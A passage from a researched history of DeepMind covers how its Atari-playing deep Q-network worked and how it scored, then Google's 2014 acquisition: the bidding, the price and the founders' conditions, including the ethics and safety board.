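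The company hired from the few groups that had kept working on neural networks. Volodymyr Mnih, who led the Atari work, had earned his doctorate at Toronto, Koray Kavukcuoglu had studied under LeCun, and Alex Graves had worked in Schmidhuber's group.

### AGI as a goal

Legg came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, independently of the physicist Mark Gubrud, who had used it in 1997. Legg told TIME that he would bring up how soon AGI might arrive and what dangers it posed in job interviews to see how applicants reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". He also recalled that Hinton and Bengio had thought his forecast crazy until they changed their minds in 2023.

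These are one founder's memories, recorded after opinion had shifted towards his view. Papers from the time give a milder picture. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) called general competency a longstanding goal of AI and cited Legg's thesis as one attempt to define it. But it proposed a way to measure progress towards that goal, and suggested video games as an "achievable stepping stone". DeepMind was unusual in making AGI the whole purpose of a company, with investors and no product.

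Legg was also unusual in saying that success might be a disaster. In an interview in June 2011 he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered disease a close second. He thought an abstract analysis of safety would be very shaky while researchers could not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work. He also feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking and starting an arms race.

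Tallinn was giving similar warnings. According to *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, he told a conference in Copenhagen that August that he had no doubt people would soon create an AI superior to humans. He worried that such machines would then wipe people out, and wished more people would think about it.

Legg's interviewer had also asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was less than five years away. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceives, and transfer its understanding from one game to another. With the Atari program, DeepMind attempted the learning but not the transfer.

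### The Atari benchmark

Bellemare and colleagues, most of them at the University of Alberta, released the Arcade Learning Environment in 2012. It connects learning programs to software that emulates the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. At each step, a program receives the screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score.

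The console suited researchers because it was simple but had over 500 games, from shooting and sports to puzzles. It has only 128 bytes of working memory, and a modern computer can run its games at up to 100 times normal speed. Bellemare and colleagues also argued that researchers who design their own tests tend to build in assumptions that favour their methods, and that commercial games avoid this because outsiders made them to challenge people.

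To avoid overfitting, which is tuning a method so closely to its tests that it fails elsewhere, Bellemare and colleagues also proposed that researchers adjust their methods on a few games and then run them, unchanged, on games they have not tried. They tuned their own methods on five games and tested them on 50 others drawn at random from 123. One of these methods, which tried to pick out the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the 50.

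### Rival methods

The standard approach in 2012 was a linear learner with hand-designed features. It estimated how good a situation was from a weighted sum of the features, and reinforcement learning set the weights. One version divided the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and recorded whether each of 128 colours appeared in each tile, which gave 28,672 yes-or-no features. Another used only eight colours but added every pair of features, about 1.6 million of them. A single weight could then apply to the combination of a green object in one place and a red one in another, such as the player's character and something to collect.

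These learners beat simple fixed strategies on 40 of 55 games, but often not by much. The best scored 5.2 on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, while a program that repeated a single action scored 3. On Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, repeating one action beat all the learners. On Tennis, nothing did better than never serving, which loses no points.

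A group at the University of Texas evolved neural networks instead of training them. Their method started with a population of networks for one game, kept those that scored best, made altered copies of them and repeated the process. Some of these networks received the positions of objects from a hand-built detector. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues objected in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that the method relied on finding one fixed sequence of moves that worked. Because the emulator runs the same way every time, such a sequence could succeed repeatedly but would probably fail after any small disturbance.

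Bellemare and colleagues also tested a planner, which does not need to learn. The emulator can save a game and return to it, so the planner used a form of tree search to try out moves before choosing one. It looked up to five seconds ahead and took about 15 seconds over each choice, so a five-minute game took 15 hours. The planner was far stronger than the learners on most games, but only because the emulator showed it exactly what each move would do, and few problems outside games come with a perfect simulator.

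### Why neural networks were rare in reinforcement learning

Combining reinforcement learning with a neural network was an old idea with one famous success, TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote in the early 1990s. The program had one hidden layer, learned backgammon by playing against itself, and came to play as well as the best human players. Similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Mnih and colleagues describe a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead to many different positions.

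There was also a theoretical objection to using neural networks in reinforcement learning. Unlike in image recognition, where the right answers stay fixed during training, the program has to estimate them from its own predictions, so each adjustment to the weights can change the answers too. Theorists had shown that with a neural network these estimates may diverge, growing without limit. Most researchers chose linear learners because they had better guarantees, which was also largely why reviewers at NIPS preferred convex methods.

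Plaat (2026) recalls in the textbook *Learning to Play* that before 2013 researchers who wrote programs for board games also widely thought neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that the master's theses of many "stubborn students" had confirmed this.

### How the program worked

DeepMind's program, a deep Q-network (DQN), converts each screen image to greyscale, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. Since one image of Breakout does not show which way the ball is moving, the network takes the last four images together as input, or 28,224 numbers. Two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer process them. The network has fewer than 700,000 weights, about a ninetieth as many as AlexNet.

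The network has one output for each of the 4 to 18 joystick actions the game allows. The output is that action's Q-value, an estimate of the total reward the program will collect if it takes the action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. To play, the program picks the action with the highest value.

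Nobody tells the program the true values. Q-learning, a method from 1989, gets around this with the fact that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

> target = reward + discount × highest estimated value among the next actions

Suppose the program moves the paddle left, the ball hits a brick and the program gets a reward of 1. It had estimated the value of moving left at 1.5. On the new screen, its estimates for the possible actions are 2, 1.2 and 0.7. The target uses the highest of these, so it is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, and the error is 2.98 − 1.5 = 1.48. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights so that the next estimate for moving left in that situation is a little closer to 2.98. If the move had ended the game, there would be no next action, so the target would be 1 and the estimate would come down.

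Repeating this update also deals with the credit assignment problem. Once moving left has a higher value, the target for the action before it rises too, and so on back through the game. If the only reward ahead is a single point, an action that leads to it 20 steps later ends up with a value of about 0.82.

The program stores its experience as records of the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen. It keeps the most recent million and trains on 32 drawn at random each time, rather than learning from each moment as it happens. Long-Ji Lin had used this method, called experience replay, for robots in the early 1990s. It lets the program learn from the same event many times. It also breaks up runs of nearly identical frames, which would push the weights first in one direction and then in another. Finally, it makes runaway feedback less likely. If the network favours moving left, new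 experience comes mostly from the left of the screen, but the store still holds plenty from elsewhere.

A program that always chose the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one. DQN therefore starts by acting entirely at random. The share of random actions falls steadily to 10% over the first million frames and stays there for the rest of training.

Two shortcuts made training practical. The program chose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated it in between. During training, every gain counted as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same learning settings would work for games with very different scoring. As a result, DQN received the same reward for hitting a 200-point target as for a 5-point one.

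Most of DQN's parts were not new. Martin Riedmiller, who co-wrote the paper, had trained networks with Q-learning since 2005 and had worked with Sascha Lange on learning control tasks from camera images. But their method compressed the images in a separate step first, and it used all the stored data for every update, so updates became slower as the data grew. DQN learned its features and values together, using small random samples of the stored data. It had no guarantee against divergence, but DeepMind saw none in any of the seven games it tested.

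### The 2013 scores

Mnih and colleagues tested the program on seven games. The table gives average scores, except for the evolved networks, where it gives the score from the single best game. The planner's scores come from Bellemare and colleagues' paper, where games stopped after five minutes, so the comparison with them is rough. The human column gives an expert player's median score after about two hours on each game.

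| Game | Random play | Best linear learner | Evolved network | Planner with emulator | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 52 | 364 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 106 | 286 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 19 | 21 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 3,616 | 6,625 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,800 | 17,343 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 920 | 5,132 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
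| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 1,720 | 2,718 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the linear learners on every game, even though the linear learners' features simplified the picture by removing the background and treating each colour separately. Because many Atari games draw each kind of object in its own colour, this came close to labelling the objects. An evolved network did better than DQN only on Space Invaders, where its best single game also beat DQN's best.

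DQN beat the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues described its play on Beam Rider as close to human, though its score was only about halfway between random play and the expert's. On the other three games it covered between 6% and 12% of that distance. The researchers thought these games were harder because they require a long-term strategy. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine has to pick up swimmers and return to the surface before its air runs out, but shooting nearby fish earns points much sooner.

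The planner beat DQN on every game except Enduro. DeepMind left the planner out of its comparison, which was fair because the planner was solving an easier problem.

### The 2015 version

*Nature* published an expanded version in February 2015, a year after the sale to Google. Marc Bellemare and Joel Veness, who had helped build the Atari benchmark, co-wrote it. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that DQN now outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games. On more than half of the 49, it reached over 75% of a professional games tester's level, on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%.

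The new version had a larger network, which trained for longer. It also had an important new part, a second copy of the network that calculated the targets and stayed fixed for thousands of updates before the program refreshed it. With only one network, learning kept changing the targets. In the example above, raising the value of moving left could also raise the estimate for the next screen, because the same weights produced both. If that estimate went from 2 to 3, the target would rise from 2.98 to 3.97.

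In Breakout, the program learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it, knocking out bricks from the back. It chose the tunnel because its network's estimates of future reward included the bricks it would hit later. DeepMind found that the estimate was about 17 while the program was clearing the lowest bricks and about 21 when it was about to break through.

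DQN's average score overstated its typical performance because a few very high scores pulled it up. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists the results for each game. Over the first twelve games in alphabetical order, DQN's average is 346% of the human level, but its median is 69%. Boxing (1,707%) and Breakout (1,327%) account for most of the difference, and on Asteroids it reached 7%. Bellemare and colleagues had warned in 2012 that averages across games could mislead in this way.

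Scores on some games also depended on where play began. When researchers started DQN from positions taken from human games, its level on Alien fell from 43% to 7%, and on Asterix from 70% to slightly worse than random play. That suggests it had learned a narrow routine for the usual opening. On Assault, however, its level rose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that it still scored 304 points on Breakout from such positions, against 28 for the human.

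The Asterix result had another cause, which researchers could fix. Q-learning builds its target from the highest estimate, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is usually too high. If two actions are both worth 2 but the network estimates them at 1.7 and 2.3, the target uses 2.3. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one network and takes its value from another, so an overestimate in one is less likely to reach the target. The change raised the Asterix score from 125 to 5,285, against a human score of 7,536.

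Random exploration was a more stubborn weakness. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, ropes and traps, the player has to make a long series of moves before scoring at all. If the first reward depended on one particular sequence of ten actions, each chosen from 18, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. DQN could not learn without a reward, and it scored zero. Bellemare and colleagues' planner also scored zero, despite its perfect simulator, because the first points were too far ahead for its search. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, improved results on this game and on Private Eye by starting training from points that a person had reached, so the program did not have to find them by exploring.

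### Generality, sample efficiency and narrowness

DeepMind had no product to show a buyer, so the Atari program had to serve as evidence of what else the company could build. The strongest evidence was that the same code learned all seven games. The researchers made only one change between games. On Space Invaders, the program chose an action every third frame instead of every fourth, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to it at the usual interval.

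DQN needed computing time and a score to learn each new game, but no new expertise. This mattered commercially because adapting a system like Watson to a new field took a great deal of manual work. Google's engineers reviewed DeepMind's code before the purchase. Afterwards, Kumaran and Hassabis suggested that the technology might one day let people ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. That was a long way off, partly because a trip has no score for a program to learn from.

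Critics objected to how much practice the program needed. The 2015 version had about 38 days of continuous play on each game, several hundred times the human tester's two hours or so. Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and other cognitive scientists argued from this gap that DQN was not learning as people do. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, as Kumaran and Hassabis pointed out, a person new to Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, while the program started with no such knowledge. But needing so much practice is still a practical problem outside games, because an emulator can run far faster than a person plays, and nobody can speed up a real robot or a patient's recovery in the same way.

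DeepMind used the same program, DQN, for many games but trained a separate network from scratch for each one. It did this even for games as similar as Pong and Breakout, which both involve hitting a ball with a paddle. The program met part of Legg's 2011 milestone by learning a range of games from the screen, but it did not transfer what it learned from one game to another.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers were testing their Atari programs in increasingly different ways, which made it hard to measure progress by comparing published scores.

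In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, including Montezuma's Revenge. By the end of 2021 a program called EfficientZero had matched the typical human score across 26 games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each.

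## Why Google bought DeepMind, and on what terms

DeepMind's founders were already negotiating the company's sale when they published the Atari paper in December 2013. The company had about 50 employees and a one-page website. Google had been building its own neural networks for more than two years, and had recently paid $44 million for a company of three people.

### Google Brain and the 2012 auction

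Google Brain began in 2011 as a part-time project. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who spent part of the week at Google, wanted to see what neural networks could do when they were far larger than a university could afford to train. Two Google employees joined him. Jeff Dean had designed much of the software that spreads a single job over thousands of Google's computers, and Greg Corrado was a neuroscientist.

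The group became known in June 2012 for a network that learned to detect cats without labelled images. The network had about a billion weights and trained on 10 million still images from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores for three days. After training, one of its units responded most strongly to human faces and another to cats. The researchers then trained it on labelled pictures as well, and it picked the right one of about 22,000 ImageNet categories 15.8% of the time, compared with about 9% for the best earlier result.

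Four months later Hinton's three-person group in Toronto won the ImageNet contest with a network about a sixteenth the size of Google's. The contest had only 1,000 categories, so the two networks' scores are not comparable, but Hinton's group evidently knew more than Google about training a network.

Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had set up a company called DNNresearch, which had no product and no other staff. After the Chinese search company Baidu made an offer for it, Hinton decided to hold an auction, which took place during the NIPS conference in December 2012. According to a 3M blog post, the bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of the field based on interviews, that they bid by email and that each bid had to beat the last by at least $1 million.

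DeepMind, then two years old, dropped out of the auction early. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay that draws on a biography of Hassabis, puts its bid at $10 million and describes this as everything the company had. Metz writes that it offered its own shares instead of cash. Baidu and Google were still bidding when Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google, because he cared more about where the three of them would work than about getting a few million more.

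Google announced the purchase in March 2013, and Hinton went to work there part-time. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, said in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that the company had offered Hinton the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

The auction mattered to DeepMind's own sale because it set a price for researchers. Google had paid nearly $15 million for each of three researchers who brought no revenue or product. DeepMind's founders knew this well because they had been among the losing bidders.

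### The bidding for DeepMind

Reporters learned of the DeepMind deal only on the day Google confirmed it. Their stories from that week rely on unnamed sources and online research, and some get basic facts wrong. *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M* (Gannes, 2014), which broke the news on the technology site Re/code, lists the investor Jaan Tallinn as a founder and leaves out Mustafa Suleyman. A Reuters story (Oreskovic and Roumeliotis, 2014) gives the company's founding year as 2012 instead of 2010.

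Most of what is known about the private meetings comes from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis at length and describes the negotiations in far more detail than anyone did in 2014. But the participants were remembering events more than ten years old, and by then they had reasons to present the sale as a wise choice. *Book review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes most of the book as carefully researched.

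Google seems to have heard about DeepMind partly through Elon Musk. According to the biographer Walter Isaacson, writing in Time, Musk talked to Hassabis about the danger of superintelligent machines and promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on its work. A few weeks later Musk described the company to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, at whose house he often stayed. In June 2013 Page approached Hassabis about joining Google.

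Hassabis did not much want to sell, but he was tired of raising money. According to Huxiu, DeepMind's third funding round, in 2013, raised $25 million, including $13.6 million from Solina Chau, who invests for Li Ka-shing. Hassabis had come to think it silly to keep proving the company's value to investors, and Peter Thiel, the first big backer, had stopped investing. Google could supply both money and computers, and Hassabis would not have to ask for them every year. He told Wired in 2015 that he had asked himself whether he would be happier looking back on a business worth billions or on having helped to solve intelligence.

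Facebook became a rival while the talks went on through the autumn. It had started a deep-learning group in September 2013 and wanted a well-known scientist to run it. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, recruited Yann LeCun, who kept a part-time post at New York University, and LeCun's colleague Rob Fergus also joined. Facebook announced LeCun's appointment in December at NIPS, which was again at Lake Tahoe. DeepMind presented its Atari program at a workshop there, and Zuckerberg came with uniformed guards. MIT Technology Review quotes the bioinformatics researcher Alex Rubinsteyn, who complained that this had crossed a boundary between universities and Silicon Valley.

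Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did, according to the *Book review*. Hassabis turned the offer down after talking to Zuckerberg, who did not seem to him to regard AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. This is Hassabis's account, but it is consistent with Facebook's agreement, two months after the DeepMind sale, to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets.

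Efrati (2014) reported the contest in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, published by The Information, a technology news service, on the evening the deal became public, so the evidence for it does not depend on anyone's later memory.

Musk made the last attempt to stop Google. In his 2024 suit against OpenAI, he argued that Google's move to buy DeepMind first alarmed him about companies controlling powerful AI. Bloomberg's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* reports that he recruited Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, to help. According to Isaacson's biography of Musk, the two left a party in Los Angeles and video-called Hassabis from an upstairs closet. Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI.

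It is not clear exactly what Musk offered. Isaacson dates the call to the end of 2013, while Mallaby says Musk tried to buy the company in early 2014. The LessWrong reviewer notes that accounts also conflict on whether Google or Musk promised DeepMind more independence, and thinks Hassabis chose mainly on computing power, which Google could credibly promise. Most of Musk's wealth was in Tesla and SpaceX shares, and it was doubtful that he could raise enough without Thiel. The reviewer also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised very large sums as independent companies. That was hard even for them, and no AI laboratory had done it by 2013.

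Emails made public in Musk's case do not establish what he offered for DeepMind. Those about the company in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) begin two years after the sale. In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that publishing AI openly, as OpenAI then proposed, might make the world more dangerous. The next month Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Losing the company evidently still bothered him, but neither email describes the bidding.

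Before signing, Google sent people to London to assess DeepMind, and Dean asked to see the code. Metz writes that Hassabis hesitated, then agreed, and that Dean decided within about 15 minutes that DeepMind's programmers knew what they were doing. DeepMind had no sales figures to examine, so reading its code was a sensible way to check how carefully its staff worked. The code could not show whether their approach would lead to general intelligence, which nobody in 2014 knew how to test.

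Google confirmed the deal to Re/code on 26 January 2014. The next day a spokeswoman told the news agency AFP that the acquisition had "indeed gone ahead" but declined to say more, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014).

### The price

DeepMind had no profits or sales on which to base a price, so the two sides argued about the value of its scientists. In Mallaby's account, one calculation valued 30 to 40 scientists at about $10 million each, or $300 million to $400 million in total. The founders wanted roughly twice that, $600 million to $800 million.

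The $10 million per person was the extra cost of getting each one as part of an existing team. It went to DeepMind's shareholders, including several investors who did no research, and Google would still have to pay the scientists' salaries after the sale. The price looks less arbitrary when compared with what researchers could earn. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said at the time that deep-learning experts commanded seven-figure pay, like first-year quarterbacks in American football. At $1 million a year, $10 million equals ten years' salary.

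The price Google paid for Hinton's company, nearly $15 million per person, supported the DeepMind founders' case for a high price. The counter-argument was that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had just won the field's most important contest, while many of DeepMind's 30 or 40 people were less exceptional.

Google has not confirmed the price, and published figures range from $400 million to about $660 million. Re/code reported $400 million without disclosing its source, as Oreskovic and Roumeliotis noted. The Information reported more than $500 million, and The Guardian gave £400 million, or about $660 million at that month's exchange rate. Later accounts, including Metz's book, Huxiu and a review of a Hassabis biography in The Spectator, have settled on $650 million.

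| Reported price | Who gave it | Price per scientist, for 30 to 40 scientists |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Re/code, January 2014 | $10 million to $13 million |
| Over $500 million | The Information, January 2014 | at least $12.5 million to $17 million |
| £400 million (about $660 million) | The Guardian, January 2014 | $16.5 million to $22 million |
| $650 million | Metz (2021) and later accounts | $16 million to $22 million |

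The $650 million figure is probably right, or close to it. It comes from writers who interviewed people involved in the sale, and it nearly matches a figure that a British newspaper published at the time. Two guesses might explain the $400 million figure. It may have come from somebody who knew only the first calculation, since 40 scientists at $10 million each make exactly that, or somebody may have copied a number in pounds as dollars.

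If the price was $650 million, it was much closer to the founders' own valuation than to the lower one. The Spectator puts Hassabis's share at $136 million, about a fifth of the total. The early investors also did well. According to Huxiu, Thiel had paid $2.3 million for nearly half of the company, though later funding rounds must have reduced that stake. One of Re/code's sources, quoted in ETCentric's *Deep Learning*, thought DeepMind had raised more than $50 million. The three investments that Huxiu lists total about $32 million, so either there were other investors or the $50 million figure was exaggerated.

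The $650 million price was small for Google, equal to about four days of its 2013 revenue of about $60 billion. Earlier in January it had agreed to pay $3.2 billion, about five times as much, for Nest, which made thermostats that learn their owners' habits. Google could therefore afford to buy DeepMind on fairly weak evidence that the research would succeed.

### Google's reasons for buying

Hiring scarce experts is the best documented of Google's possible motives. Re/code's sources called the deal largely a purchase of talent. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that there were only about 50 deep-learning experts in the world, many of them still graduate students, and that DeepMind employed about a dozen. He thought Google bought the company mainly for these employees.

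Bengio's figure of 50 must refer to a narrow group at the top of the field, because many more people than that could train a convolutional network. Most teams in the 2013 ImageNet contest used one. But in January 2014 an outsider could see very little of DeepMind except its people. The company had sold nothing and had published papers that Bengio called "fairly high-level".

A shortage of experts cannot explain the whole price, though. Hiring Bengio's dozen one at a time, at $2 million a year each for five years, would have cost Google $120 million, less than a third of the lowest reported price. But the researchers might not have come. They had chosen a start-up that openly aimed at general intelligence, under a leader they liked, when several of them could have earned more elsewhere. Google was buying an organisation that had already persuaded them to work together, which is harder to replace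 than a group of individual hires.

Competition from other companies for such researchers may also have raised the price. In a blog post that January, the machine-learning researcher Braun (2014) listed Google's purchase of Hinton's company, Facebook's hiring of LeCun and a new Amazon laboratory under Ralf Herbrich, with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. He wrote that companies had already been investing heavily in the field, but never at this price. Shortly before the deal, Norvig estimated that Google employed "less than 50 percent but certainly more than 5 percent" of the leading experts in machine learning.

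If Bengio's count was right, buying DeepMind gave Google about a quarter of the world's deep-learning experts, whom rivals would then have had to hire away from it. Rivalry with Facebook does not explain why Google first became interested, because Page approached Hassabis in June 2013, three months before Facebook had a deep-learning group. Google also did not have to outbid Facebook, if Mallaby is right that Facebook offered more. A rival bid probably helped the founders reject the lower valuation and may have made Google act faster.

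Page discussed the purchase publicly in March 2014, less than two months after the sale, when the broadcaster Charlie Rose interviewed him at the TED conference in Vancouver. He traced Google's interest from search to speech recognition and then to the network that had learned to recognise cats from YouTube videos. He showed a video of DeepMind's program learning to play Atari games. He was impressed that it was given only the pixels and learned by itself, and that the same program could learn many games. He invited the audience to imagine the same intelligence applied to a person's schedule or information needs.

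This is the strongest evidence that Google wanted a general method of learning. It comes from the man who, according to Gannes, led the deal himself, and it dates from before anyone knew how the purchase would turn out. It was also partly a sales pitch, since a chief executive who has just spent several hundred million dollars will naturally show the audience his best demonstration.

The Atari method alone was not worth that much to Google, however. DeepMind had applied for a patent on it in October 2013, but the paper it published in December explained the method, and a competent group, certainly including Google Brain, could write its own version. Google Brain had done little work on reinforcement learning, though, while DeepMind's team had spent three years on it. Google's interest in a general method and its interest in staff were therefore largely the same, and they explain why it chose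 this team over other clever people.

Page's belief in general AI is harder to judge, because the most vivid testimony comes from Musk. In April 2026, Musk told a court in Oakland that Page had predicted an AI utopia in 2015 and had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Roytburg (2026) adds in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk gave this insult as the reason OpenAI exists. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk was a bad loser with a rival company.

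The date of the quarrel is uncertain too. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) links it to Musk's 44th birthday party, in July 2015, which Page attended. Isaacson's biography puts it at another birthday party, in 2013. If it happened in 2015, it cannot have influenced the sale and shows only what Page thought eighteen months afterwards. Isaacson also describes late-night conversations before the sale in which Musk kept raising the dangers of AI and Page dismissed them.

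Better evidence comes from Page himself, who said in a 2000 interview, when Google was two years old, that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google, because a perfect search engine would understand everything on the web. In 2012 Google hired Ray Kurzweil, a well-known inventor who had long predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence. Page was therefore unusually ready to take DeepMind's goal seriously at a time when, as Legg recalled, many researchers found talk of AGI ridiculous. This would explain why the chief executive handled the purchase of a 50-person company himself. It also made Google attractive to Hassabis, who had just met a different reaction at Facebook.

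The press in 2014 mostly wrote about products. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, listed better search results, more relevant advertisements, photo tagging and voice recognition. He also mentioned Google Now, an assistant that guessed what information a phone's owner wanted next. David Bader of Georgia Tech told him that Google Now could already give directions to work, but that predicting what a person would do required the new technology. Google had also bought Nest and several robot makers and was testing self-driving cars, though Kopytoff said it was unclear whether DeepMind would be involved in any of that.

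These reasons were guesses by reporters and analysts, because Google gave none. They also fit Google Brain better than DeepMind, since Brain already worked on speech and photographs. The analyst Jan Dawson told Kopytoff that nobody would be able to point to a product and say AI had contributed a certain part of it.

Where Google put DeepMind gives a little support to the product motive. Sterling, in *DeepMind Buy Another Google "Moonshot" Of Sorts*, cites a second Re/code report that DeepMind would work with the search division, known inside Google as Knowledge, and closely with Dean's team. Sterling thought the purchase sensible and not very expensive, and expected the promise of AI to take many years to fulfil. Page's remarks about schedules suggest that he may well have hoped for useful products eventually. But a company that mainly wanted better photo tagging could have got it more cheaply,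 and would have had no reason to let the team go on pursuing general intelligence in another country.

### The terms

Besides money, the founders asked that DeepMind stay in London, that Google not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that Google set up an ethics and safety board to oversee how the technology was used.

Of the terms, only the ethics board was widely reported in January 2014. Efrati's headline mentioned it on the first evening, and Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* described it as a condition of the deal. People involved in the sale later described a ban on military use, which the stories by Re/code, Reuters and MIT Technology Review do not mention. The ban is still credible, because the participants' accounts agree and DeepMind's leaders repeated it in public while Google owned the company. Its exact wording is unknown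 because neither side published the contract.

Hassabis wanted to keep DeepMind in London because it could recruit from British and European universities there with less competition than in California, and because its staff would be several thousand miles from managers who might want help with that year's products. Google already had offices in the city, so this was easy to agree to.

Google also gave up little by accepting the military ban in 2014, because almost all of its revenue came from advertising. When it bought Boston Dynamics, a maker of walking robots, in December 2013, it said it would honour that company's existing contracts with the Pentagon but did not plan to become a military contractor. The promise to DeepMind went a little further, because it restricted Google in a field where the company had no military business yet.

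The board was the unusual request. Companies that buy start-ups often promise to leave the management alone for a while, but they do not normally agree to outside supervision of how they use what they have bought. According to the LessWrong reviewer, Suleyman pressed hardest for the board. For Legg and Tallinn, who had both been warning about the dangers of AI, the sale created a new risk, because a small company that thought its work might be dangerous was handing it to one of the largest companies in the world. A board was a way to keep some say in how that work was used.

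Google had reason to agree because the founders were much of what it was buying. Huxiu describes keeping Hassabis as the core condition of the deal. If he had left, others would probably have followed, and Google would have lost most of what it had paid for. This gave the founders more influence than sellers usually have, but only while they were hard to replace. Once Google owned all the shares, they could object to a decision or resign, but they could not take the company back.

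Reports at the time did not say who would sit on the ethics board, whether it could overrule Google, or what would happen if the two disagreed. Popular Science wrote that it had "no idea" what an ethics board for the project would mean.

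## The promised oversight of DeepMind after the sale

Google kept its simplest promise to DeepMind's founders, that the company would stay in London, but three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving to California after Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026. Google said he was taking on a larger role in science and long-term strategy. The promises of an ethics and safety board and a ban on military use were harder to keep, because either might stop Google from doing something it wanted to do.

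### The ethics and safety board

Ten days after the sale, Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on an ethics board. They could only guess whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction. The Guardian spent three years asking both companies who sat on the board, what it discussed and whether it had met, and received only one on-the-record answer.

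At a January 2016 press conference about DeepMind's Go-playing program, Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well". He said that its purpose for the time being was to educate its own members, and that there was nothing yet worth announcing.

The board had first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Elon Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company. Metz and colleagues reported this eight years later, citing three people familiar with the meeting. The meeting ended without agreement, so Hassabis's description five months afterwards was generous.

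Musk was an awkward choice of host. He knew the subject and took the dangers seriously, but he had tried to keep Google from buying DeepMind, and by one account he had quarrelled bitterly with Larry Page a month before. That summer he also took part in the discussions that led to the founding of OpenAI, a rival laboratory, in December. In 2015 few people outside Google understood advanced AI well enough to oversee DeepMind, and some of them were likely to become its competitors. This may be why a DeepMind spokesperson said in 2017 that bringing in independent experts from outside AI was crucial, although they would need a lot of time to learn about it.

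The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the delay, telling The Guardian that a board concerned with long-term issues should be set up well rather than quickly. That is a fair reason to go slowly, but it does not explain the secrecy, since DeepMind could have published the members' names without disclosing anything they discussed.

In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), Hodson described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the sale told him that both companies had signed it in the year before the deal closed. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of the Ethics Board. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

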